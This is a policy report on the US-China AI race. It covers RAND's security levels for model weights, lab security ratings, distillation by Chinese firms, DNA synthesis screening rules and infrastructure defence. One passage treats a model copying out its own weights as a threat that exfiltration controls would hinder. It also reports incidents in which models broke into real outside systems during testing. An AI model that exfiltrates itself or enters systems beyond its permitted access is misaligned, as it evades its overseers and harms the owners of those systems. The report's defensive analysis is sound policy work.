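RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. They listed 38 ways to steal weights in nine categories, which include malicious code, stolen passwords, compromised suppliers, bribery and physical break-ins. They sorted attackers into five classes by skill and resources, and asked which classes could carry out each kind of attack. Each security level (SL) is the protection needed to stop the attacker class of the same number, so SL3 should stop the third class. SL3 also includes everything in SL1 and SL2.

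| Level | Attacker it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Regular software updates, multifactor logins, staff access limited to what each job needs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, logs of every sensitive action, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them, approval by more than one person, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of defence |
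| SL4 | Most ordinary operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, vetting of investors, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage cut off from every network, supervised access for everyone, hardware and software only from extremely reliable sources, eight independent layers |

SL2 mostly means applying ordinary security measures everywhere. A company that spends heavily on one kind of defence is still exposed wherever its other defences are weak, and a thief who finds a forgotten copy of the weights can bypass them all.

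Under SL3, a lab assumes that the attacker is already inside, either as an employee or on an employee's computer. Researchers can still query the model and run experiments on it, but only through a restricted program that has no command for exporting the weight files. Some of the experts wanted to cut the number of people with any access to the weights to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

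At SL4, defenders no longer trust software alone at critical points. One measure is a hardware limit on how fast data can leave. Suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes and the hardware lets out no more than 10 megabytes a second. Copying them would take more than two days at full speed, long enough that somebody should notice. But a popular service that sends its customers a trillion tokens a day, at about four bytes each, sends out 4 terabytes of legitimate text, or roughly 46 megabytes a second, and the limit would block most of it. These figures are invented, but they help explain why RAND's experts argued so heatedly about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and cheap, while others thought them useless and very harmful to ordinary business.

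In 2024 RAND judged that no one could yet reach SL5. Some of the required equipment did not exist, and developers would probably need help from the national security agencies.

The levels are less precise than they look. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and differed over details of SL3. Above that they split, with some believing that the SL3 measures would stop every attacker and others that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. A rating of SL2 or SL3 is therefore fairly solid evidence of a company's security, while a claim to have reached SL4 would need a good deal of explanation.

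### Where the laboratories stand

In early December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic at SL3 or slightly below. The Reuters version, in Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, attributes the rating to two people familiar with the matter and adds that Reuters could not verify it. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, gave a similar assessment, saying they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", according to Free Press Journal (2026). The rating describes how well the companies could resist a theft and does not mean that one has happened.

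Anthropic concedes much of this in its own documents, which is better evidence than an anonymous rating because the admission is against the company's interest. A security blogger describes the appendix on weights in Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (2026) in ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic designed its current protections to stop cybercriminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or state hackers who chain together previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic said that no frontier developer, including itself, meets the higher standard of stopping those attackers.

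The company calls these protections ASL-3, a level on its own scale that is separate from RAND's SL3. RAND's SL3 covers insiders, so a company whose protections exclude the most sophisticated ones would rate SL3 or slightly lower. The admission is therefore consistent with the newspaper's account.

Anthropic lists ten security controls, including limits on outgoing data, two-person approval for access to the weights, and hardware keys for logging in. It blacked out caveats to six of the ten without identifying which six, so outsiders cannot judge how well the controls work. It also promises "moonshot R&D for security" against the world's best-resourced attackers, to be finished by the time AI doubles the pace of AI progress. thezvi (2026) quotes the plan in *Anthropic Risk Report* and complains that weight security is still stuck at ASL-3.

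OpenAI has said less in public. Babel's *FT*, a Ukrainian summary of a July 2025 Financial Times report, describes changes that began in 2024 and sped up after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025. OpenAI limited each secret project to a "tent" of approved staff. People working on the model o1 had to check that a colleague was inside the tent before discussing it in a shared office. The company moved much of its technology to computers without an internet connection, put fingerprint scanners on some doors, and allowed only specifically approved internet connections. Several of these steps resemble parts of SL3 and SL4, but they don't by themselves meet either level.

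The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, guessed that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. He stressed that nobody states this publicly. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, has written to five companies about their security.

AI companies have a reason to pay for some of the security that is justified, because a theft would deprive them of valuable property. But other people would bear most of the harm if a criminal misused a stolen model or the country lost its lead. Strong protection also slows a company down against its American competitors, so each has a reason to wait for the others. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the laboratories could do much more and should "frankly be required" to. A requirement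 that applied to all of them would remove the disadvantage among American companies, but not against Chinese ones.

### Why the lower levels pay under either reading

RAND's security levels SL1 to SL3 would keep most of their value even if China had no AI industry. A criminal group that stole a model could use it without any safeguards to hack banks or hospitals, or sell it to someone who would. RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders were a serious danger.

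The same defences work against a model that copies itself out, which multipliercg's *Securing AI from exfiltration* lists among the main dangers. A model working as a programmer inside a laboratory has something like an employee's access. Limits on outgoing data and a second person's approval would hinder it as they would a dishonest employee. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) provides some evidence that models enter systems they shouldn't. It describes three incidents in which the company's models broke into real computer systems after a mistake in an outside test environment gave them access to the internet. The evidence is only indirect, because Anthropic had switched off the models' cyber safeguards for testing and the systems belonged to others.

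Securing model weights protects against misuse only for a short time. Most of the best known Chinese models are open-weight, and they trail American models by only months. A criminal who fails to steal this year's American model may be able to download something similar next year. Still, a few months give software companies time to fix the flaws that a new model can find.

If China is an instrumental rival, security also protects the US lead. The value of that protection depends on how likely a theft is and how much it would set the country back, but it can hardly be negative.

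If China sincerely wants to cooperate, security makes each side's restraint credible. Suppose the two governments agreed to keep a model that can design pathogens away from the public. The agreement would achieve little if a third country or a gang could steal the weights, and neither government could rely on the other's promise unless it believed the other's laboratories were secure. China would also have to stop publishing weights, at least for the models the agreement covered.

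In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader with a smaller lead can take fewer precautions without falling behind, so a theft that narrows an American developer's lead could also make it less careful.

Chinese leaders could sincerely fear an AI disaster and still want their intelligence services to find out what American laboratories have built, as governments that cooperate on other dangers routinely spy on each other. Even an American who completely trusts China's statements about safety therefore has a reason to guard against theft. If China is instead a fast follower, theft would probably be rarer, because China would have less use for the newest secrets and more use for cheap products, but security would still be worthwhile for domestic reasons.

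### A theft compared with ordinary catch-up

Chinese developers can shorten the American lead without stealing anything. The lead here is the gap between the best models that each side can use. Suppose it is six and a half months, and Chinese developers close two months of it a year by their own efforts. If a thief instead copied the best American model for them on the first day, the lead would fall to zero.

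Immediately after the theft, the American developer's lead is zero. The developer keeps improving its models while the stolen copy stays the same, so the lead grows by a month every month until China's own laboratories overtake the copy. From then on, the lead is what it would have been without the theft. If China also learned enough from the copy to move its own laboratories forward by two months, the lead ends up two months shorter.

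| Months after the theft | No theft | Theft, nothing learned | Theft, two months' worth learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 6.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 6 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 3.5 |
| 12 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 |

Under these assumptions, a single theft from which the thief learns nothing does all its damage within about six months, which is a good reason not to treat every theft as the end of the race. But the stolen model could matter most during those months, for instance if it can find software flaws that nobody has fixed yet. The lasting harm comes from what the thief learns and from repeated theft. A thief who could copy the newest model every three months would never be more than three months behind, however much the American laboratories spent on research.

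### The higher levels depend more on China

SL4 and SL5 mainly protect against states, and they slow research. Rosen said that stronger protection would mean isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and restricting employees' access, all of which would slow work on improving models. RAND's experts gave widely different estimates of how much productivity would fall.

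The example can also show how much slowing might be worthwhile. Over the first year, the lead averages 5.5 months without a theft, and 2.8 months if a thief strikes on the first day and learns two months' worth. If SL4 slows American research by 10 percent and stops every theft, the lead averages 4.9 months. Counting only the lead, SL4 is then worthwhile if the chance of such a theft without it is above about 22 percent. If SL4 slows research by only 2 percent, a chance of about 4 percent is enough. If it stops only half of all thefts, both thresholds double.

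Someone who considers China a determined rival may well put the chance of an attempted theft far above 22 percent, though an attempt could fail. Someone who considers it a sincere partner would put the chance lower, but not at zero, because other states also steal. RAND's fourth class of attacker includes many of the world's intelligence agencies, and RAND cited a claim that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million a year on cyber operations. North Korea could do a lot of harm with a stolen model, but it probably lacks the chips and researchers to overtake anyone. Much of the value of SL4 therefore depends on China.

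If China turns out to be a partner, the main loss from SL4 is a slightly shorter lead, which matters least in that case. SL4 is therefore a low-regret measure if it slows research by a few percent. If it slows research by 10 percent or more, the loss of useful research would not be small, whatever China intends. A developer could limit the slowdown by giving SL4 protection only to its most dangerous models and guarding the rest at SL3.

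SL5 would cost even more, and it did not exist when RAND wrote its report, so requiring it immediately would be hard to justify. Developing the technology for it is much easier to justify. Many of the experts independently recommended *confidential computing*, which keeps data encrypted in memory while a processor works on it, so that even someone who controls the surrounding machine can't read the weights. The SL5 Task Force has been building prototypes and trying to turn SL5 into a standard that companies could adopt. RAND warned that some of the necessary changes would take years. Doing this work now does not slow any model's release, and it would let a country tighten security quickly if the danger from state hackers grew.

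The government could also give AI companies classified assessments of who is trying to break in and how, as Rosen recommends. The companies can't buy this information, and receiving it takes very little of their researchers' time.

### Distillation goes round the locks

Distillation copies much of a model's ability without access to its weights. SL5 security would not prevent it, because the copier trains on answers that the developer sells to any customer.

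In September 2026 the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI said in an advisory that China-based AI companies were distilling American frontier models (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*). OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of the same thing in early 2025.

On 10 September Anthropic followed with *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), an account of operations it had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It attributed 151 million exchanges with its Claude models between May and July to Alibaba, and called this the largest illicit distillation campaign against Claude so far, according to Qubit's *Anthropic* (2026), a Hungarian report. Anthropic said Alibaba wanted the answers to improve its own Qwen models. It also accused Moonshot and DeepSeek of passing some of their users' conversations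 to Claude without telling the users.

These claims call for some caution because Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and made the attributions itself. Staff at a large technology company might use Claude for ordinary programming. Moonshot and DeepSeek could have passed on conversations to collect training data or to give their customers better answers.

The number of exchanges also does not show how much ability Alibaba gained. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's risk report counts a distillation attack as successful only if the attacker collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and the attacker's model really improves on tests of programming, hacking or biology. The figure of 151 million exchanges bears only on the first condition. Estimates of distillation's overall effect, such as the Institute for Progress's, are no firmer, because clever Chinese engineering could also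 explain why China lags less than its chip shortage suggests.

There is better evidence that the method works in principle. Anthropic trained basic models on real transcripts of Claude's work, measured how much they improved, and then tested two defences. One replaces Claude's private reasoning with a summary. The other uses a smaller model to condense the passages of 50 to 500 tokens that Claude writes between steps of a task. The defences clearly reduced the improvement on programming and hacking tests, so the original transcripts must have been passing on some ability. The results for biology were mixed. In August the defences covered only Fable 5, and Anthropic described them as "not yet highly robust" against people deliberately trying to get round them.

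Such defences let honest customers see less of how the model reached its answer, which makes its mistakes harder to find. Stricter identity checks, another common proposal, would turn some customers away. The United States mainly gains time against a rival or a fast follower. It would gain much less if China were a partner, so the value of this measure depends more on China's intentions than the value of SL3 does. The companies already have commercial reasons to protect their products, which weakens the case for spending public money on this measure.

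Anthropic also pointed out that as developers make distillation harder and check their customers more strictly, stealing the weights becomes a more attractive way to get an unrestricted model. If a government pressed companies to stop distillation but left their weights at SL3, it might push the most capable attackers towards theft. It makes more sense to improve the security of the weights first, or at least at the same time.

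### Secrecy and what China can see

Tighter security also makes American laboratories harder to observe. If Chinese officials can't see what American developers are doing, they may assume the worst and rush, much as Americans did when they overestimated the number of Soviet missiles. Under an agreement to slow down, secrecy would also make cheating easier. Even a China that sincerely wanted to cooperate could then legitimately object to American security, and the part of the measure's payoff that depends on China could turn negative, though the measure had seemed safe.

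How serious this is depends on what developers hide. A company can protect its weights without concealing its safety tests, its accidents or the start of a large training run. "Tents" like OpenAI's are more of a problem, because they hide new methods from most of the company as well as from the Chinese. Openness is not always safer. As in the race models, Chinese officials who knew exactly how far behind they were might be calmer or more reckless, depending on the size of the gap.

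Some security details must stay secret because a list of weaknesses would help attackers. But redacting caveats also hides them from American officials and the public. One way around this is to give trusted outsiders access. When the Financial Times story appeared, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, was calling for independent evaluators to have access to developers' internal systems. An evaluator could confirm that a company followed its safety rules without revealing how its models work. Chinese officials might not believe an American evaluator, though an evaluator who made a false statement would risk having an accident expose it.

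Security can also drive away people the laboratories need. The Financial Times report on OpenAI's new rules noted concern that suspicion of spies was feeding xenophobia in American technology companies, which employ many researchers of Asian origin. Qian's figures suggest that most Chinese-origin researchers at American institutions have stayed so far. If clumsy investigations persuaded some of them to leave for Chinese laboratories, they would take knowledge that someone who stole the weights would lack. A company can avoid much of this by applying the same checks to everyone with the same access, wherever they were born, and by building systems in which no single employee can copy the weights. Such systems also protect honest researchers, who have less to fear from investigations or blackmail if they can't take the files.

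## Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Better security at American AI laboratories does nothing about the open-weight models that anyone can already download. But someone who used one of those models to plan a biological attack would still need physical material. Most ways of engineering a dangerous virus require synthetic DNA, which specialist companies make to order and send by post. Synthesis screening means checking each order, and the customer who placed it, before the company makes and ships the DNA.

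Screening DNA orders requires no work from AI developers and does not delay their models, so the main objection to safety measures in a race, that the US would lose its lead, hardly applies. DNA suppliers and laboratories bear the costs. China matters instead because about a third of the companies that make gene-length DNA are there.

### From order to shipment

An order is a string of letters that stand for the bases of DNA. The supplier's software compares the string with databases of known pathogens and toxins and flags any *sequence of concern*, a stretch that helps make an organism or toxin dangerous. A flagged order needs a closer look but may be legitimate, since vaccine researchers, for example, order pieces of dangerous viruses. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the rules the White House issued in 2024 let suppliers exempt flagged sequences that posed no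 known risk.

The supplier then checks the customer. *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* compares recent American, British, industry and international standards and finds that they largely agree. The supplier confirms the identity of everyone who orders. If an order contains a sequence of concern, the supplier also confirms that the customer is a legitimate user and that the intended use makes sense. In practice, an employee often checks publication records, university affiliations and sanctions lists, and may write to the customer with questions. The supplier then makes the DNA or refuses the order, and may report the customer to the authorities.

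Suppliers also keep records, which let investigators trace DNA after an incident and can reveal a suspicious pattern across several orders. *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, from the US health department's preparedness office (ASPR), explains that federal guidance extends to anyone who passes the DNA on. A scientist who gives a colleague a sequence of concern should check that the colleague is a legitimate recipient and record the transfer.

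For a long time, the list of dangerous sequences was the weakest part of the screening system. According to *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), an Institute for Progress guide written by staff of the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, no government had issued a sufficiently detailed list by June 2026, so suppliers used different databases. Suppliers lost honest customers if they flagged too much but might break a future law if they flagged too little. A consortium of suppliers, software makers and scientists has now sorted more than 1.1 million sequences by risk, and regulators can adopt its classification.

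### What it costs suppliers and laboratories

Comparing sequences costs little because several good tools are free. Checking customers costs more because people do most of the work. IFP cites a study in which a human reviewer cost $14.04 per customer, while an AI-assisted check cost $1.18 and was at least as accurate. A typical gene-length order costs $70 to $210, so for a customer who ordered only once, the human check would add 7 to 20 percent to the price and the AI-assisted check 0.6 to 1.7 percent. For a laboratory that orders every month, either check would add very little to the total cost.

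Screening has drawbacks besides its cost. Jason Gammack, whose company makes synthetic DNA, concedes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening delays some orders and occasionally means turning business away. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects the newest federal rules to give university biosafety officers a great deal of extra work, according to 王方 (2026) in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese account of a *Science* news report. These burdens will fall most heavily on scientists who work on dangerous viruses, some of whom are developing the vaccines that a pandemic would require.

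Each supplier pays for its own screening while everybody shares the protection, so a supplier that skips screening can charge less than one that screens. Without good records, nobody may ever trace misused DNA back to the company that made it. This helps explain why Gammack and other suppliers have asked Congress to regulate them.

Companies that ask for regulation may also want it to burden their smaller competitors. Mehta and Hopkins (2026) acknowledge this risk in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*. They propose clear public standards and a competitive market in screening services, so that small suppliers don't have to build their own systems.

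IFP cites British research estimating that mandatory screening in the United Kingdom would return £3.50 for every £1 spent, mostly by making a pandemic less likely. The estimate depends on a guess about how often attacks would otherwise happen, and IFP knows of no case in which anyone built a biological weapon from synthetic DNA. Still, the policy would pay for itself even if the benefits were only a third of the estimate.

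### What AI changes

AI can give an amateur knowledge that once took years of training, but he would still have to obtain the DNA. Sentinel Bio and its partners examined more than 200 other ways to obstruct a biological attack, such as controlling pipettes or safety cabinets, and none looked as promising as controlling DNA synthesis. Nearly every route to an engineered pathogen requires synthetic DNA, and an order for part of a smallpox genome reveals much more about a customer than an order for pipettes does.

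Only one randomised trial, reported by Hong and colleagues in February 2026, has measured how much AI helps novices in a real laboratory. Active Site, a research organisation, randomly assigned 153 people with little experience of laboratory biology to work with mid-2025 language models or with the internet alone. For eight weeks they attempted tasks that together resemble making a virus from synthetic DNA. About 5 percent of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with about 7 percent of the internet-only group. The models therefore gave no measurable help with the job as a whole, but fewer than a dozen people finished, too few to rule out a moderate effect.

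Writers at IFP, which helped pay for the trial, emphasise that the AI group did better on 16 of the 17 tasks. If AI made no difference and the tasks were independent, such a lopsided result would occur about once in 7,000 trials. But the tasks were not independent, because the same people did all of them, so the evidence is much weaker than that figure suggests. It still suggests that AI helped somewhat with the separate steps. Researchers at SecureBio and RAND later read the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models often gave wrong advice, according to a summary in Homeland Security Newswire. More accurate models would presumably help more, but nobody appears to have published a similar trial with a 2026 model.

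AI can also weaken the checks themselves. A study led by Microsoft researchers, published in *Science* in October 2025, found that AI protein-design tools could redesign dangerous proteins so that screening software, which looks for a resemblance to known threats, often missed them. The researchers worked with the software's makers on a patch that greatly improved detection, though not to 100 percent. IFP adds that a few harmless proteins redesigned in a similar way did not reliably keep their function in laboratory tests, so a sequence that the software misses may produce nothing dangerous.

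For this reason IFP ranks the problem below suppliers not screening at all. The margin may not last, since protein design tools are improving quickly. Newer screening methods try to predict what a sequence would do, instead of only checking what it resembles. Whichever method suppliers use, the software will need regular updates, and a law that fixed one list of sequences would soon be out of date.

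### The American rules in late 2026

American policy on screening was voluntary for most of the past two decades. The health department published guidance in 2010 and updated it in 2023. In April 2024 the White House issued the Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, under which scientists with federal life-science funding were to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screened orders. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* describes the White House framework's two planned stages. Suppliers would check sequences of 200 letters or more from 26 April 2025, and sequences as short as 50 from 13 October 2026.

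Nine days after the first stage was due to start, Trump signed an executive order that gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework. In its AI Action Plan that July, the administration promised to require institutions with federal research funding to use suppliers that screen orders, and to enforce the requirement instead of trusting suppliers' own declarations. *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, from the conservative American Enterprise Institute, cites the plan as one of several signs of bipartisan support. But officials missed the 90-day deadline by 15 months, which left suppliers and universities unsure which rules would last.

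The replacement came on 5 November 2026. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that also works on biological risks, describes the rules in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Federally funded scientists may buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must run every order of 50 letters or more through software that NIST, the federal standards institute, has verified. It must also confirm who its customers are, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.

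NIST will maintain the list of sequences of concern and test suppliers and their software with mock attacks. The testing fixes a weakness in the 2024 framework, which let suppliers vouch for themselves. Independent tests found that some suppliers that claimed to screen orders did it badly. An institution can lose its funding immediately for a violation and be ineligible for more for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

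The policy takes effect in stages and does not fully apply until October 2027. It binds only people who take federal money, and an estimated 25 percent of human-pathogen research in the United States has no federal funding. A supplier that sells only to private customers can ignore the new rules, although export and toxin laws already oblige it to screen for some regulated sequences, as *Securing the U.S. nucleic acid synthesis industry* points out. A later president could rewrite the policy. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford University, doubts that NIST has the money to do so much work so quickly.

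Only Congress can require every gene synthesis provider to screen. In January 2026 Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced S. 3741. The bill would direct the Commerce Department to make all providers screen orders and customers, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). A House bill, H.R. 10197, followed on 31 August and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to the bill tracker PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). In June David Baker, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had joined other scientists and former officials in an open letter for mandatory screening, according to GEN's *Open Letter* (2026).

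| Measure | Whom it binds | How officials check compliance | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 framework | Scientists with federal life-science funding | Suppliers declare that they comply | Replaced |
| November 2026 policy | Scientists with federal life-science funding | NIST verifies the software and tests suppliers | In stages until October 2027 |
| S. 3741 | Every supplier that sells to American customers | Audits and mock attacks | Not passed |

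By mid-November NTI was aiming for a law early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce theirs.

### Machines that print DNA on the spot

A benchtop synthesiser makes DNA inside a laboratory, so no supplier sees the order. The 2024 framework covered sales of these machines. The new policy goes further and requires them to block any job that verified software has not authorised, with limited offline use under conditions that NIST must approve. A connected machine could send each sequence to a screening service and wait for permission. IFP thinks modern cryptography can also make screening work on offline machines.

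The requirement applies only to new machines. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins University, worries about those already in laboratories. The policy encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy old machines back, but does not require them to. There is good reason to act early, while few machines are in use, because manufacturers can build a lock into a new model far more easily than they can add one to thousands of old ones. Yet Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) wrote in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, the day after the policy came out, that Sentinel Bio could not find anyone who works on this problem full-time.

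A secure machine can be inconvenient for a laboratory, for instance when the screening service is down or rejects a harmless design. Some companies will also dislike sending unpublished sequences to outsiders. Screening software that runs on the customer's own computers can avoid much of this, but then NIST needs a way to confirm that nobody has altered it.

### Who screens abroad

Nobody can say exactly how much of the world's synthetic DNA supply is screened. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, who promise to follow a common screening protocol, account for most of the world's gene synthesis capacity, according to AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026). But *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only a small fraction of more than 700 known providers have screening that outsiders can identify.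 Both figures could be right if the big companies screen and many small ones do not. Some companies may also screen without advertising it.

About 200 providers worldwide make gene-length DNA. IFP puts 33 percent of them in China, 25 percent in the United States and 11 percent in the European Union. These are shares of companies, not of the amount of DNA sold.

Two of China's major suppliers, BGI and Tsingke Biotech, belong to the consortium and have attested that they screen. GenScript, which has large operations in China, also screens voluntarily, according to EIN Presswire's *Experts call on Agriculture Minister to close AI-enabled biosecurity gap* (2026), a campaign press release from Australia. An attestation is weaker evidence than a test, whether the supplier is Chinese or American.

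Mehta and Hopkins describe China as the largest market without national guidance on synthesis screening. China's Biosecurity Law, in force since 2021, makes buyers register certain listed equipment and biological agents so that officials can trace them, but this rule does not require DNA suppliers to check every order against a list of dangerous sequences. Chinese suppliers that screen orders therefore do so mainly because of their industry commitments, reputation or foreign customers. The European Union has proposed a law that would make screening compulsory, and Mehta and Hopkins expect it to adopt the law in 2027.

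### A worked coverage example

If a share $c$ of the world's suppliers screen orders and always refuse dangerous ones, an attacker who tries one supplier at random fails with probability $c$. If he tries $n$ suppliers, he fails only if all $n$ refuse, which has probability $c^n$. With 80 percent coverage, he fails 80 percent of the time if he tries one supplier but only 33 percent of the time if he tries five. An attacker who never gives up will eventually reach a supplier that does not screen, so protection falls towards zero, the level that the weakest supplier offers.

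This overlooks what happens after a refusal. If the supplier reports the attempt, the police may find the attacker before he tries again. Let $r$ be the chance that a refusal leads to his arrest. On each attempt he gets the DNA with probability $1-c$ and the police catch him with probability $cr$. Otherwise he starts again. The chance that the police eventually stop even an attacker who never gives up is

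$P = \dfrac{cr}{1 - c + cr}$

The table takes $r$ to be 30 percent, an invented figure.

| Share of suppliers that screen | One attempt | Five attempts, no reports | Unlimited attempts, with reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | under 0.1% | 7% |
| 50% | 50% | 3% | 23% |
| 80% | 80% | 33% | 55% |
| 95% | 95% | 77% | 85% |

In the last column, raising coverage from 20 to 50 percent adds 16 points of protection, and raising it from 50 to 80 percent adds 32. IFP's more elaborate model follows a similar pattern, with patchy screening achieving almost nothing and protection improving quickly once coverage passes 50 or 60 percent. IFP therefore sets a target of 80 percent and considers voluntary adoption too slow. Its model also counts people who never try because they fear being reported.

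Deterrence works best if attackers cannot tell which suppliers screen. IFP therefore prefers laws that cover a whole country to public lists of companies that screen. The new American policy fits this advice badly. Scientists need to know which suppliers NIST has certified, and anyone who sees the list can also tell which suppliers are not on it. A law that covered every supplier would remove the problem within the United States, but not abroad.

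The formula can also be applied to national shares of gene-length suppliers, assuming that suppliers screen only where a law requires it. An attacker outside the United States can buy from any supplier. If only American law requires screening, coverage $c$ is 25 percent and protection $P$ is 9 percent. If European Union law also requires it, $P$ is 14 percent. If Chinese law does too, $c$ reaches 69 percent and $P$ reaches 40 percent. Real protection is probably higher in each case because some companies screen voluntarily, but a Chinese law would probably add more than a law in any other single country could.

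### What holds whatever China intends

Chinese law matters much less if an attacker needs the DNA delivered in the United States. If every American supplier had to screen orders, and nobody could import synthetic DNA from foreign suppliers that don't, the attacker could buy legally only from companies that screen. This would take a law like S. 3741, because the November policy covers only customers with federal money. More than 120 experts, parliamentarians and members of the public have asked Australia's agriculture minister to impose a similar import condition using her existing powers over import permits, according to the Australian press release.

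Import rules are hard to enforce at the border. American agents can seize suspicious biological material but have no standard procedure for identifying it, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology*. A tube of DNA looks like any other tube of clear liquid. Certifying suppliers before they ship would be easier than inspecting parcels, and it also works on foreign companies that want to keep their American customers.

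Compulsory screening at home passes the no-regret test comfortably. It protects Americans against domestic criminals, disturbed scientists and cults, who pose a threat whatever China does. A Chinese rival would learn nothing from it that helps build more powerful AI. Chinese laboratories might ignore the American example. Whether China is a rival or a fast follower, some Chinese suppliers might win business from American ones in countries without rules. That loss should be small, because customer checks cost between $1 and $14. Screening would do little against a Chinese state weapons programme, which could make its own DNA, but it would not help such a programme either.

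The worst outcomes come from badly designed screening policy, and they are the same whatever China intends. Universities afraid of losing their funding could discourage work on dangerous viruses, which could leave the US less ready for a natural pandemic. Officials could also treat screening as sufficient. Gronvall calls it one tool among many, because some ways to alter a pathogen do not start with synthetic DNA, and she wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness. Monrad and colleagues accept that screening may become less robust than they had hoped and say they would shift their effort elsewhere if it did.

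### What needs Chinese suppliers to screen

A pathogen made abroad can reach the United States in a day, and American law has little control over DNA that never enters the country. Part of the value of screening therefore does depend on Chinese suppliers. Three things could persuade them to screen, some of which depend more on Chinese goodwill than others.

Screening requirements that work through buyers depend least on China's intentions. Mehta and Hopkins cite market research that puts American customers' share of the world's synthetic DNA purchases at 30 to 40 percent, and they estimate that American rules could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of global orders. IFP knows of a German supplier that adopted better screening software because its customers wanted to qualify for American research grants. A Chinese supplier has the same commercial reason to improve its screening, whatever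 its government thinks about AI. But the November policy doesn't require suppliers to screen other customers as carefully as American ones, so the benefit outside the United States may be smaller than the market figures suggest.

American policy on Chinese biotechnology could undo this incentive. The BIOSECURE Act restricts federal dealings with certain foreign biotechnology companies, and the White House budget office is due to publish its first list of these "companies of concern" by 18 December 2026, according to Legal 500's *The Double Helix Bind* (2026). There may be good reasons to list a particular company, but a DNA supplier that can no longer sell to federally funded Americans loses one of its main reasons to meet American screening standards, and it can still sell to everyone else.

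Consortium members in both countries already follow the same protocol, and an international standard for synthetic DNA gives them a common reference. Industry standards like these survive political quarrels fairly well because companies can follow them without any agreement between governments. Their weakness is the supplier that never joins, which is the one an attacker would look for. Mehta and Hopkins also warn that mistrust between the two countries discourages companies from telling each other about suspicious customers. In the coverage example, that would lower $r$, the chance that a refusal leads to an arrest.

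A Chinese screening law would do the most good, but it also depends most on what China's leaders want. A sincere partner would have an obvious reason to pass one, and a rival might too, since an epidemic that began with DNA from a careless company in Shenzhen would kill Chinese citizens first. That is grounds for some optimism, though the same incentive has existed for years without producing a law. The United States can make passing one easier by offering NIST's test methods to any country that asks. Better screening gives a rival no significant military advantage, so the United States loses little if a Chinese regulator accepts the offer for selfish reasons. NIST should keep the detailed results of its mock attacks confidential, because they would show which suppliers had failed.

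## Defending critical infrastructure against AI-enabled attack

Most of the defence against hacking has to happen at the target, because a hacker needs only a computer and a way into the system. Synthesis screening, by contrast, works because an attacker has to buy synthetic DNA from a company that can refuse the order.

Private companies and local governments own most of America's critical infrastructure, the systems that supply power, water, health care and communications. A typical utility uses one set of computers for office work such as billing and email, and another to open valves, start pumps and trip circuit breakers. Attackers usually get into the office network first. The control equipment is often decades old, and updating its software may require the operator to shut down part of the plant.

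Utilities, software makers and government agencies do most of the defending, so the work, like DNA screening, barely slows AI developers.

### What AI has changed so far

AI models have become good at finding software flaws that attackers could exploit. In April 2026 Anthropic said that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The same skill helps defenders who find a flaw first.

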